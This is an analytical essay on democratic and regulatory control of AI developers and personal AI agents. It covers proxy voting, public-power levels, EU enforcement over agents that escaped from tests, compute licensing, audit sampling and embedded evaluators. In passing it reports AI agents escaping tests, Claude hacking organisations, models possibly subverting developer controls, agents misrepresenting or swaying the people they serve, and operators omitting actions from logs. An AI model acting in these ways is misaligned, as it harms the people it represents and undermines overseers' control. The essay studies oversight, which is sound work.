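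*Democracy on Mars 3* treats predicting a voter's answers as the simplest use of a personal AI and advising her as a more ambitious one, with larger gains and risks. She still makes the final decision, but this protects her only if she sometimes rejects the advice, because an adviser's questions can shift her preferences.

Reisman wants loyal personal agents to bargain with institutions over data and terms of use, but he thinks AI should augment human collective decision-making and never replace it. The boundary between bargaining and collective decision-making is hard to draw, because ordinary dealings also help to uphold democratic rules. A company may obey a court partly because customers and suppliers would avoid it if it didn't. If agents chose suppliers only on price and quality, this pressure would weaken without anyone having voted to weaken it. Ruth's shopping agent would need to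 notice when a company defied a court and ask whether she still wanted to buy from it.

Even people who take proxies seriously disagree about whether they should vote. In Lavi's model, agents cast real votes. Schneier and Sanders think a legislature of proxies could make government more responsive, but for now they want AI to increase people's own engagement. A legislature could try the idea by starting with agents that prepare a ballot for the principal to approve. Ruth would save most of the reading time and still cast the vote herself. People who never opened the ballot would go uncounted, as they do now.

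## What makes public preferences binding on developers and governments

Suppose Ruth approves her agent's ballot, millions of other people do the same, and a 60-day waiting period wins. The developer can still start using its new model after 14 days. For the vote to bind the developer, someone else must have the authority to set the period, and the developer must lose more by defying that decision than by accepting it. A company can announce that it has given up the authority and later take it back, so the first condition is weak without the second.

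### The Democracy Levels framework

*Democratic AI is Possible* sets out a scale for how much power an authority, such as a company or a regulator, has handed to a democratic process. The scale is modeled on the numbered levels of autonomy for self-driving cars. The table applies the scale to the waiting period.

| Level | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The company decides alone. | The company picks 14 days. |
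| L1 | The public advises when the company asks. | A citizens' assembly recommends a longer wait, and the company interprets this as it likes. |
| L2 | The public writes a complete decision, which takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it by a procedure or criteria fixed in advance. | The assembly's 60-day rule applies unless the board rejects it on grounds it published beforehand. |
| L3 | The public's decision binds the company if it is feasible and answers the question asked. | The company has to wait 60 days. |
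| L4 | A condition fixed in advance triggers a binding process. | Whenever a model passes a capability threshold, an assembly meets to set its wait. |
| L5 | Public bodies that check one another also decide when and how such processes happen. | These bodies can change the threshold or replace the assembly with a referendum. |

L2 requires a text precise enough to implement. "Developers should act responsibly" would not qualify, because a company could claim to obey it whatever it did. This is a problem for methods that tend to produce bland statements, as Habermolt did.

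At L3, the company still chooses whether to consult the public and on what. It could give the public a binding choice over its chatbot's name while keeping every safety decision for itself. An organisation can also be at different levels for different decisions, for example L2 for releasing models and L4 for the document that guides their training. A level therefore means little unless we know which decisions it covers.

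A higher level isn't always better, either. The framework separately rates the quality of the process, the authority's ability to hand over power, and the public's trust in the arrangement. If the assembly is unrepresentative or easy to manipulate, L3 binds the company to a bad decision. *Democratic AI is Possible* argues that the moral case for handing over power is stronger when a decision affects outsiders, when they can't reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the cost of consulting them. The first two conditions clearly apply to the organisations that Claude hacked.

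### Where existing programmes stand

For Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI system through Polis. Anthropic removed duplicates, changed some of the wording and trained a research model on the result. It later used one of the clauses to train a deployed model. *Democratic AI is Possible* places this process somewhere between L0 and L1. Unlike most survey respondents, the participants changed a real product, but Anthropic could have refused any of the clauses, including the one it used.

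The same exercise would have reached L2 if Anthropic had fixed its rules for editing and rejecting principles before seeing them. It would have reached L3 if Anthropic had committed to adopting the result. Both changes are possible with existing technology and require only that the company commit before it knows what it will have to give up.

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme funded experiments with democratic processes. The grants gave recipients no power to decide anything, so I would put the programme at L0, or at L1 if OpenAI took a result into account. *Democratic AI is Possible* outlines a more ambitious arrangement, in which the public would repeatedly deliberate on how models should behave. Their conclusions would feed into a document like OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes the behaviour the company wants, and a democratic body would oversee the process. The arrangement's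 level would depend on whether OpenAI could reject the conclusions.

Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project's international survey, doesn't fit the scale neatly because no developer runs it. The project can ask the public questions that a company would prefer to avoid, an advantage over an exercise the company commissions. But a developer that never asked for the answers has made no promise about them and can refuse them by doing nothing, so the survey is L1 at most.

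Meta's Oversight Board regularly makes binding decisions about individual posts, which *Democratic AI is Possible* rates as L4, although Meta didn't design the board to represent the public. Meta's Community Forums on AI are meant to be representative, but they only advise the company.

### A voluntary accord and an enforceable law

Law is the most familiar source of leverage, and the United States and the European Union have recently approached it very differently. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers. Companies promise to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and unauthorised access, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor, and have an independent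 board committee oversee the whole process.

Trump called this "self-policing". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, and the companies will meet to develop standards themselves. These meetings carry some legal risk. Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. If a statute imposed the same standards on everyone, rivals would have less to agree on among themselves.

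The accord now has deadlines, so outsiders can tell when a company is late. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will aim for the board committees to review compliance by the same date. But the accord is voluntary, so a late company might face only some embarrassment and perhaps stronger support for the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress with many of the same principles.

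The public has a small role in American policy through the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October. The group is supposed to work with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, among others, and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. This role is L1 because the officials don't have to do what these groups want.

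The European Commission has had enforceable powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). A Commission spokesman warned in September that "in extreme cases" it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

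The power to withdraw a model probably matters more than the fine. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million, so if it expected to gain €1 billion by ignoring a rule, it could pay the fine and still be €400 million ahead. Losing access to the European market would be much harder to treat as a business expense.

So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November about agents that had escaped from tests. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the companies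 had reported incidents, as the law requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed people, reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings as early as December, though it may wait until January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. The AI Act's research exemptions may complicate the case, because the escapes happened during testing. The same people said the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

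The Commission also needs enough staff to use its powers. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, counts 38 people in the new enforcement team. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the organisation Pour Demain recommended at least 160 supervisory staff for general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission also faces political pressure, since Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

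Europeans still don't decide how long a developer must wait. The Commission enforces what legislators have already written, and a citizen who wants a different rule has to change the law. European law does give individuals some power to start a case. Mätzler reports that the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, has launched complaint and whistleblower tools. For some rules, people can also go directly to court, without having to persuade a busy regulator to prioritise their case. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that individuals and organisations have been able to enforce the ban on AI systems that generate such images this way since 2 December.

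A statute could require a regulator to adopt the public's waiting period or defend another in court, and give every citizen the right to bring the case. That would put the regulator at L2. Such a statute would protect against quiet neglect much more easily than against an open change of mind, because a later legislature could still repeal it. But repeal would require a recorded vote, for which voters could punish the legislators.

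### Public purchasing and funding

A government can also impose conditions as a customer. The Trump administration is adding an AI chatbot to America.gov, a website for federal services, and Crowell & Moring report that the programme requires zero data retention. Companies that want the work must meet that condition even if no general AI privacy law exists. An agency could likewise refuse any model whose developer had waited less than 60 days before using it in further research.

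How well a condition on public contracts works depends mostly on how much the government buys. If the contracts bring in 3% of a developer's profits and the condition would cost it 5%, the developer will give up the contracts. Several governments buying together could make the contracts worth keeping, but they would have to be willing to go without the best model for a while, which may be difficult for an agency that has already built its services on it.

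Governments can also use public money to reward companies for sharing power. *Democratic AI is Possible* suggests advance market commitments, in which buyers promise, before a product exists, to purchase it if it meets certain conditions. Governments might promise $500 million in contracts to developers that let the public make binding decisions about release. The purchasing agency holds the leverage in such a deal. Unless the public can also bind that agency, a government can use the conditions to get what it wants from developers and present the result as democratic control.

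### How many users have to leave together

Personal agents could give users a similar kind of leverage by moving them to another provider at the same time. If $k$ users leave, the company loses profit of $m$ on each while they are away, and yielding would cost it $C$, then it does better to yield when

$$k\,m>C$$

Suppose a developer has ten million subscribers who each pay $20 a month, half of which is profit. Each subscriber who leaves for a year costs the developer $120 in profit. If waiting 60 days instead of 14 would cost the developer $180 million, more than 1.5 million subscribers, or 15%, would have to leave for a year before ignoring them would cost more than waiting. This threshold is sensitive to the assumptions.

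| Assumption | Subscribers needed (more than) | Share of all subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| They stay away for a year | 1.5 million | 15% |
| The company expects half of those who threaten to leave to do it | 3 million | 30% |
| They come back after three months | 6 million | 60% |
| They stay away for a year, but yielding costs $1.2 billion | 10 million | 100% |

In the last row, losing every subscriber would cost the company only as much as yielding. Exit therefore works best against decisions the company cares little about, such as a minor change to its terms, and may be weakest when the company thinks its future is at stake. Free users have little leverage because the company may save money when they leave. A hospital group with 10,000 paid accounts has as much leverage as 10,000 individual subscribers and is far easier to organise.

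The company can also pay subscribers to stay. If 1.6 million threaten to leave and each would stay for a $50 discount, keeping them all costs $80 million, less than half the cost of yielding. Each has a reason to accept, because one more departure makes almost no difference to the waiting period. Ruth's agent may accept too, unless she has told it that the 60 days matter more to her than the $50.

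A conditional pledge would help with part of this. Agents could promise to leave only if at least 1.5 million others promised the same by a deadline, so nobody would leave alone. Users could still be tempted to take the discount once the company offers it. They also need a service to switch to. If every rival waits 14 days, the threat to leave is credible only if users are willing to go without a comparable service. A platform that controls or blocks their agents may also be able to stop them from organising at all.

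### Giving a community control of an agent's computing

When users leave, a developer loses money, but withholding an agent's computing power stops the agent itself. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a way to do this with agents already in use. In each time period, the people affected decide whether the agent may run and how much computing power it gets.

Everyone taking part is a verified human with an allowance of a special currency, which they can spend on authorising the agent or on halting it. The agent has no allowance. If the people on one side contribute $c_1, c_2, \dots$, that side's effective support is

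$$S=\Big(\sum_i\sqrt{c_i}\Big)^2$$

which favours many small contributions over one large one. In the paper's example, five supporters give 4 units each and a single objector gives 36. The objector has spent more, 36 against 20, but effective support is 100 against 36, so the supporters are ahead.

The agent may start if its effective support reaches a quorum and its lead over the opposition reaches a set margin. A smaller margin is enough for it to continue, so that it doesn't stop and start with every small change in opinion. Suppose the quorum is 60, the margin to start is 50 and the margin to continue is 20. The agent starts with a lead of 64. If one supporter drops out in the next period, support falls to 64 and the lead to 28. The agent keeps running, although it could not have started with that lead. If a second supporter drops out, support falls to 36, which is below the quorum, and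 the agent stops.

A larger lead releases more computing, up to a ceiling set by outside safety evaluators. No amount of support can raise that ceiling or authorise an agent that the evaluators consider unsafe. The decision then becomes a signed licence that names the model, the amount of computing and an expiry date. The chip stops running the agent when the licence expires, so nobody needs to obtain a court order or trust the company to comply. This hardware exists only as prototypes.

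The company also posts a bond, which it forfeits if the agent causes verified harm. The money goes only to harmed people who had contributed to the halt side. If the agent runs, everyone's contributions, including the objectors', go toward computing and oversight. A resident who expects to lose therefore has to help pay for the agent to keep a claim to compensation, though a token contribution would be enough.

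Chandra and colleagues overstate their case when they say that their rule filters out wealth. The same objector could outweigh all five supporters by giving 121 units instead of 36. Splitting the original 36 units between four false accounts would work even better, because they would then count as 144. Equal allowances and reliable proof of identity would prevent both. The model assumes proof of identity but doesn't require equal allowances.

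The mechanism also needs a community with clear membership, real disagreement about the agent, repeated decisions and an agent whose impact depends on how much computing power it gets. Someone must be able to establish afterwards whether the agent did harm. An agent that allocates electricity on a local grid or manages a shared scientific computer fits well. General-purpose consumer chatbots and personal assistants fit badly, which excludes the products for which OpenAI and Anthropic are best known.

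Chandra and colleagues exclude weapons and every other irreversible use. The community controls an agent by refusing to renew its licence, but that can't undo permanent damage done on the first day of the licence period. The amount people will contribute shows how much they want the agent, but it is poor evidence that the agent won't cause a catastrophe. For irreversible uses, Chandra and colleagues want the safety limit to override the vote completely. They admit that even a suitable agent may take some irreversible actions before a halt takes effect.

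Whoever holds the key that signs the licences has the final power. If the developer holds it, the arrangement is voluntary again. Chandra and colleagues don't expect commercial platforms to adopt the mechanism for their own purposes. They suggest that a regulator could require it, or that a community could use it for an agent it already owns. To make the mechanism more attractive, they would cap a company's liability at the value of its bond while the agent stays within the authorised limits. That could be a bad bargain for the public if the bond is small compared with the harm.

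Chandra and colleagues consider the deepest problem to be that the agent may influence the people who vote on it, and they leave this problem unsolved. The agent could behave especially well before each decision, or persuade residents that they need it. Basing compensation on verified outcomes instead of popularity reduces the incentive to do this, but doesn't stop a persuasive agent from winning the next vote. Their results are proofs about a model, and they report no trial with real people. The main theorem also assumes that everyone knows how much everyone else values the agent.

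### The objection that public decisions are slow or ill-informed

Defects in public decision-making matter more when the decisions bind a developer. *Democratic AI is Possible* concedes that democratic systems can be very slow but argues, without giving any timings, that better methods could speed them up. An assembly that needs three months can't rule on every new model in an industry that releases one every few weeks.

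The assembly could still set a rule in advance, such as requiring developers to wait 60 days or until independent testers have finished. Officials could then apply the rule to each model in an afternoon. In an emergency, a regulator could act first and let an assembly review the decision later. Under the framework, emergencies are a reason to choose a lower level of public control. Someone would have to define an emergency beforehand, because a developer racing a competitor may see emergencies often.

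The rules also have to specify whether the developer can use its model while people deliberate, because delay benefits the developer if it can and its opponents if it can't. Relying on officials doesn't avoid delay either. The Commission, which had no assembly to consult, was still assessing answers about the escaped agents four months after its powers took effect.

*Democratic AI is Possible* agrees that laypeople shouldn't make technical decisions, just as they shouldn't diagnose patients, but argues that many decisions about AI depend largely on values, and that citizens' assemblies have dealt with similarly complex problems after hearing from experts. This is persuasive where the technical questions can be separated from the questions of values. For example, how quickly hospitals can patch their computers is a factual question, which Ruth knows more about than most AI researchers, while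 how much risk to accept to get a better model sooner is a question of values. But the amount of risk an assembly accepts depends on how quickly it believes hospitals can patch their computers, so whoever chooses its experts has a good deal of influence over the result.

Virkkunen told reporters that AI companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. An assembly might still know less than the companies do, which is a reason to make its early decisions easy to correct. A first rule on waiting periods could operate at L2 and expire after two years. The developer could veto the rule only on grounds published in advance, such as proof that the wait would delay a security fix. The assembly would then have two years of evidence when it decided whether to renew the rule.

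## How agents and their decisions can be audited

Once a public vote can make a developer wait 60 days, the developer and its opponents both have a reason to tamper with the vote. An audit has to check that each agent said what its principal would have said, that officials counted correctly, that each agent belonged to one person entitled to vote, and that the developer behind the agents kept its obligations. Passing one check is little evidence of passing the others. Officials could count perfectly and still misrepresent Ruth because her agent wrote 60 where she would have written 90. Even if her agent reports her view accurately, a rival campaign could swamp it with fifty thousand fake agents.

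| What to check | Record needed | Who checks | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent said what its principal would say | The interview, memory, messages and ballot, plus the principal's own answer to the same question | The principal, and an auditor who samples many principals | The principal overrules the vote before it is final, and the agent's maker fixes the fault for everyone |
| The count was correct | Every ballot, in a form outsiders can add up, and the counting rule | Anyone with a computer | A recount |
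| Each agent belongs to one entitled person | The electoral roll and a list of the credentials issued | Officials and party observers | Officials cancel false credentials, or hold the vote again |
| The developer kept its obligations | Test results, incident reports and internal safety decisions | An outside auditor with access to the company | A regulator fines the company or orders changes |

The remedy for a false agent depends on when it is discovered. Officials can cancel its credential before the vote, but once its secret ballot is mixed with the others, nobody can find and remove it. If 400 false agents voted, the result can stand if the margin was 10,000, but people have to vote again if it was 300.

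### Action logs

An action log lists what an agent did and when, which version of the model it ran on, what instructions it had, what it read, and whether its principal approved. The useful entries for Ruth's complaint are the ones just before her agent moved from 90 days to 60.

Whoever keeps the log could rewrite it later. A common protection uses a hash, a short code calculated from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. Each entry includes the hash of the one before, and every hour the operator sends the latest hash to several outside organisations. If the operator then edits an earlier entry, all the later hashes change and no longer match the copies those organisations hold.

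This prevents anyone from secretly rewriting entries, but it can't show that the operator's original entries were true or complete. An auditor can partly check both by comparing the record from Ruth's agent with other participants' copies, such as the drafting agent's record of the messages it received from her agent. Chandra and colleagues point to prototype chips that could also supply evidence of which model ran and how much computing it used.

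They also separate facts that a machine can attest from judgements about harm, which people should be able to challenge. Similarly, in Ruth's case, a log can establish that her agent offered 60 days at five past two, but not whether she would have made that offer. The agent's explanation is weak evidence on this, because a language model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with its decision.

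### Identifiers, credentials and proof of personhood

An identifier is a name or number that distinguishes one agent from another, so that a complaint about agent 4,471,902 leads to the right log. An identifier alone doesn't prove which agent is using it, because another agent could use the same number. A credential is a signed statement about the agent from someone trusted by the party dealing with it.

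Suppose the electoral office issues a credential to Ruth's agent. The agent generates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key. The office signs a statement that the holder of that public key may speak for one registered voter on AI bills until 31 December. The agent signs its messages with the private key. Anyone who receives a message can check both signatures and look up whether Ruth has cancelled the credential. These checks show that she authorised the agent, but not that the agent is loyal, because a platform agent could also hold a valid credential.

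Several early schemes for agent credentials concern shopping. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, records what a user has authorised an agent to buy in a signed "mandate". Visa followed a month later with a protocol in which agents sign their requests, so that shops can tell approved agents from other bots. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology proposed a project on identifying and authorising agents inside organisations, using existing security standards. These efforts address only part of the problem for voting, which also requires that nobody gain extra votes by using several agents.

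An election needs something closer to proof of personhood, which is evidence that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account. The issuer of that proof has to compare each applicant with everyone already enrolled. It might use government records, use a biometric such as the iris scans taken by the company World, or ask existing members to vouch for applicants. People without papers can't use government records, nobody can replace a stolen iris pattern, and a group of friends can vouch for people who don't exist.

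Ruth then has to use her credential without revealing who she is. Her agent can do this with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that lets a checker confirm that a statement is true without learning anything else. The agent proves that it holds one of the ten million valid credentials without revealing which one. It also sends a code calculated from Ruth's secret key and the number of the bill. If the agent votes twice on the same bill, the codes match and the office counts only one ballot. The code is different for each bill, so nobody can link her votes.

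None of this stops Ruth from selling her credential or a dishonest issuer from issuing credentials to invented people. For a national vote, the electoral roll already keeps out many invented people, and it also covers age and residence.

### Open counts and secret ballots

A count is easiest to check when the office running it publishes every ballot. If nine agents rank three options, such as audits, licences and voluntary standards, anyone can redo the Schulze count by hand in a few minutes. But removing names from the ballots protects voters less than it seems to. With ten options, a vote buyer can tell a voter which one to rank first and give her one of the 362,880 possible orders for the rest. Another voter is unlikely to submit the same ranking, so he can check whether she complied by looking for it in the published file.

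Cryptographic voting systems let people check the count without seeing readable ballots. A typical one works as follows:

1. Several trustees, such as rival parties, jointly create an election key. Anyone can encrypt a ballot with the public part, but only the trustees acting together can decrypt one.
2. Ruth's agent encrypts her ballot and gives her a tracking code.
3. She either casts the ballot or challenges it. If she challenges it, the software must reveal what it encrypted, and she discards that ballot and makes another. Software that alters votes can't know which she will do, so it risks exposure each time.
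4. The office posts all the encrypted ballots, and Ruth looks for her code on the list.
5. The office adds up the ballots while they are still encrypted, which some kinds of encryption allow. The trustees decrypt only the totals and publish a proof, which anyone can check, that they did so correctly.

This can work for rankings because the Schulze method needs only the totals for each head-to-head contest. Each agent submits an encrypted 1 or 0 for every pair of options, with a proof that these values form a valid ranking. The public would learn only that the nine agents' contests ended 6 to 3, 7 to 2 and 5 to 4, so the vote buyer would have no file of individual rankings to search.

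The trustees are a weak point. If enough of them collude, they can read individual ballots. One careless trustee can also make the result impossible to recover if the system needs all of them to produce it. The International Association for Cryptologic Research had to repeat its 2025 election because one of three trustees lost a key.

Personal agents also reopen a problem that the encryption had solved. A secret ballot prevents voters from proving how they voted, because a vote buyer or a bullying employer would ask for that proof. But Ruth can check her agent only if she can read in its log how it voted, and she can then show that log to anyone. The company running the agent may be able to read it too.

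Estonia addresses a similar problem by letting people who vote online vote again, with only the last ballot counting. Under the same rule, Ruth could show her employer the agent's log and then overrule the agent in private. This fails if the employer holds her credential or watches her until the deadline. Designers could instead leave real votes out of the log and test the agent on practice bills, but then Ruth could never check the vote that counted. Cryptography can keep ballots secret while making the count public, but nobody has a good way to keep them secret while also fully recording what someone's agent did.

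### How many checks are enough

Siddarth wants systems that people can audit "at a very achievable level of effort", and random sampling puts a number on that effort. Suppose agents misrepresent their principals in a fraction $p$ of their actions, and auditors check $n$ actions at random. The chance that they miss every error is $(1-p)^n$, so to find at least one with 95% probability they need

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

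If 1% of agents' actions misrepresent people, auditors need to check 299 actions at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. If the rate is 0.1%, they need to check 2,995. The total number of actions hardly matters. At the 1% rate, auditors need 299 checks for ten million actions and about 258 for a thousand. At two minutes each, 299 checks would take one auditor about ten hours. If 299 people each checked one action by their own agent, each would spend two minutes.

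She would learn much less by working alone. If her agent votes on forty bills a year and errs 1% of the time, it has a two-thirds chance of making no mistakes that year. She could read every entry, find nothing wrong, and still not know whether agents like hers misrepresent one person in a hundred.

The right number of checks also depends on how close the vote was. If one side won by 0.4% of ballots, agents could have turned a tie into a win by switching only 0.2% of them. Auditors would need 1,497 checks to have a 95% chance of catching at least one error at that rate. The agents tested so far make errors far more often. In Hall's trial with students, agents got 38% of votes wrong, so ten checks would find an error about 99% of the time. With agents like that, auditors should measure how large the errors are and which side they favor.

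Random checks can easily miss harm to a small group. Suppose a million people have agents, and the agents work well for everyone except 500 speakers of one language, whose instructions they always misread. A random sample of 299 actions has only about a 14% chance of including an action taken for one of those speakers. If the auditors sample that language group separately, a single check finds the fault. But they have to suspect the group beforehand, and the records have to show who belongs to it, so somebody has to hold more private information.

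An operator can also leave its agents' worst actions out of the log, so that a sample of the remaining entries makes their conduct look better than it was. Fixing the log's hash before anyone draws the sample stops the operator from altering the chosen entries undetected, but it doesn't reveal omissions. To find those, auditors have to start with records outside the log, such as messages that other agents received, and check whether each has an entry.

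Audits can also miss errors that reviewers don't recognise. If reviewers notice only half of the errors, finding a 1% error rate takes 598 checks, and if they notice none, no sample is large enough. Ruth can judge better than a stranger whether she would have held out for 90 days, unless her agent has gradually changed her mind. To detect such influence, auditors could keep a comparison group of people whose agents never discuss politics with them, and track whether their views diverge from those of other users.

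Few users of Habermolt ever revised their agents' statements, so auditors cannot rely on volunteers. They would have to invite people at random, probably pay them, and follow up with those who don't reply.

### Illinois and the first compulsory audits

Outsiders know little about how developers test the agents they sell. The 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic survey of 30 deployed agents, found that 25 of them disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, will soon require developers to disclose more to the state, although mostly about models rather than agents. Unlike the California and New York laws on the most capable AI models, it also requires an annual independent audit (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

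The audits start on 1 January 2028 and apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over $10^{26}$ computing operations. Each developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and each year an auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with it. Because the developer writes the framework, an auditor could correctly report compliance with weak rules. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk also would not cover an agent that miscast a million votes, because it is limited to contributing to certain incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

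To keep audits independent, neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the findings. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, though the company can require auditors to read them on its premises and take no notes. The company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) says that full reports go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, but the Act lets the company redact their copies too.

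A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations. Even for the smallest company covered, $3 million is about 0.6% of a year's revenue. Only the attorney general can sue, so Ruth could report a serious incident to the state but couldn't take the company to court under this Act.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. TechNet's objection is stronger, because the Act tells auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices,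 and a competent firm may not know what those are for AI safety. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, says it is hard to learn much from a test beyond the settings in which the testers ran it. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, adds that results vary more as testers move from one model to many interacting agents.

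Lawmakers weakened the bill slightly before passing it, by moving its start date from 2027 to 2028 and ruling out private lawsuits. Companies may also comply by following equivalent federal rules, if Illinois designates any. The White House accord probably wouldn't qualify, because the federal rules would have to require independent audits and the accord is voluntary.

California lawmakers have considered regulating AI auditors. AB 1405, introduced in 2025, would require them to enrol in a public state registry, where people could also report misconduct. A registry makes bad auditors easier to trace, but it doesn't stop developers from hiring them.

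### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers have acted before 2028. In September 2026 Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had started work.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing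 a chapter on biological and chemical weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Employee-like access is an improvement on earlier practice. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, its private evidence consisted of existing documents the company shared, written answers to questions and interviews with key staff. Evaluators with this access can look for documents that nobody thought to offer them.

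Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company concedes the parallel is imperfect. A bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't ask them to leave. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents, and that whatever they don't reach will go unreviewed. The evaluators also choose where to look, so they can infer little about one department from finding nothing wrong in another. Choosing is still sensible, because the worst problems in a company are rare and random checks would seldom find them.

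OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of what Altman promised, because each group gets only the access its assessment needs rather than the access an employee has. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to test, for example, whether models have tried to subvert OpenAI's controls during internal use. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

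Some evidence suggests that outside reviewers will criticise a company that gives them access. In May, METR (2026) judged that the part of an Anthropic risk report about the automation of AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that this part relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

Readers often can't check such conclusions for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came from a separate project with high access, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The assessment states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions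 made METR's work harder to check, but said the details could show competitors how to speed up too. He may well be right, and the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR's judgement where it previously had to trust Anthropic's.

### Who appoints and pays the auditor

METR is in an unusually comfortable financial position. It takes no payment for this work, according to its *Featured Research*, although developers give it access and free use of their models. In August, METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. It still depends on developers for access, which they could withdraw if they disliked a report.

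Accenture's ties to Anthropic are more obvious. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly to evaluate models, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Illinois bars auditors with a financial interest in the developer, but the Act doesn't define "financial interest", so a court might have to decide whether a partnership like this counts.

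An auditor also depends on employees who are willing to talk. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. The Illinois Act protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it does not list the auditor as a recipient of such reports.

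Illinois could reduce developers' influence over their auditors by assigning the auditors itself, so that no company could replace a strict one with a more lenient one. It already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the Act, and could add the price of the audit to that charge. Assigning auditors would give the state considerable influence over them, which is tolerable when they inspect a private developer but a bad idea when they inspect a vote that the state has run. Each party and campaign should be able to appoint its own auditor for such a vote.

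Checking whether agents represent people faithfully would be comparatively cheap. If auditors paid people $20 per check, 2,995 checks would cost about $60,000. The companies that supply the agents could easily pay this for every major vote, provided that someone else draws the sample.

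## Whether governance can keep pace with agent interactions

Auditors can use random checks to estimate how often agents go wrong, however many agents there are. But people still have to work out what happened in each serious case, decide who was responsible and correct the problem. Whether they can keep up depends partly on how fast these cases multiply. In her talk, Siddarth says that interactions will "increase exponentially compared to the number of agents". The written summary adds that they will outpace "linear governance capacity", a comparison she doesn't make in the talk. CIP makes the narrower claim that potential interactions grow exponentially faster than the number of agents. Neither Siddarth nor CIP supports the claim with a calculation.

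### How fast interactions grow

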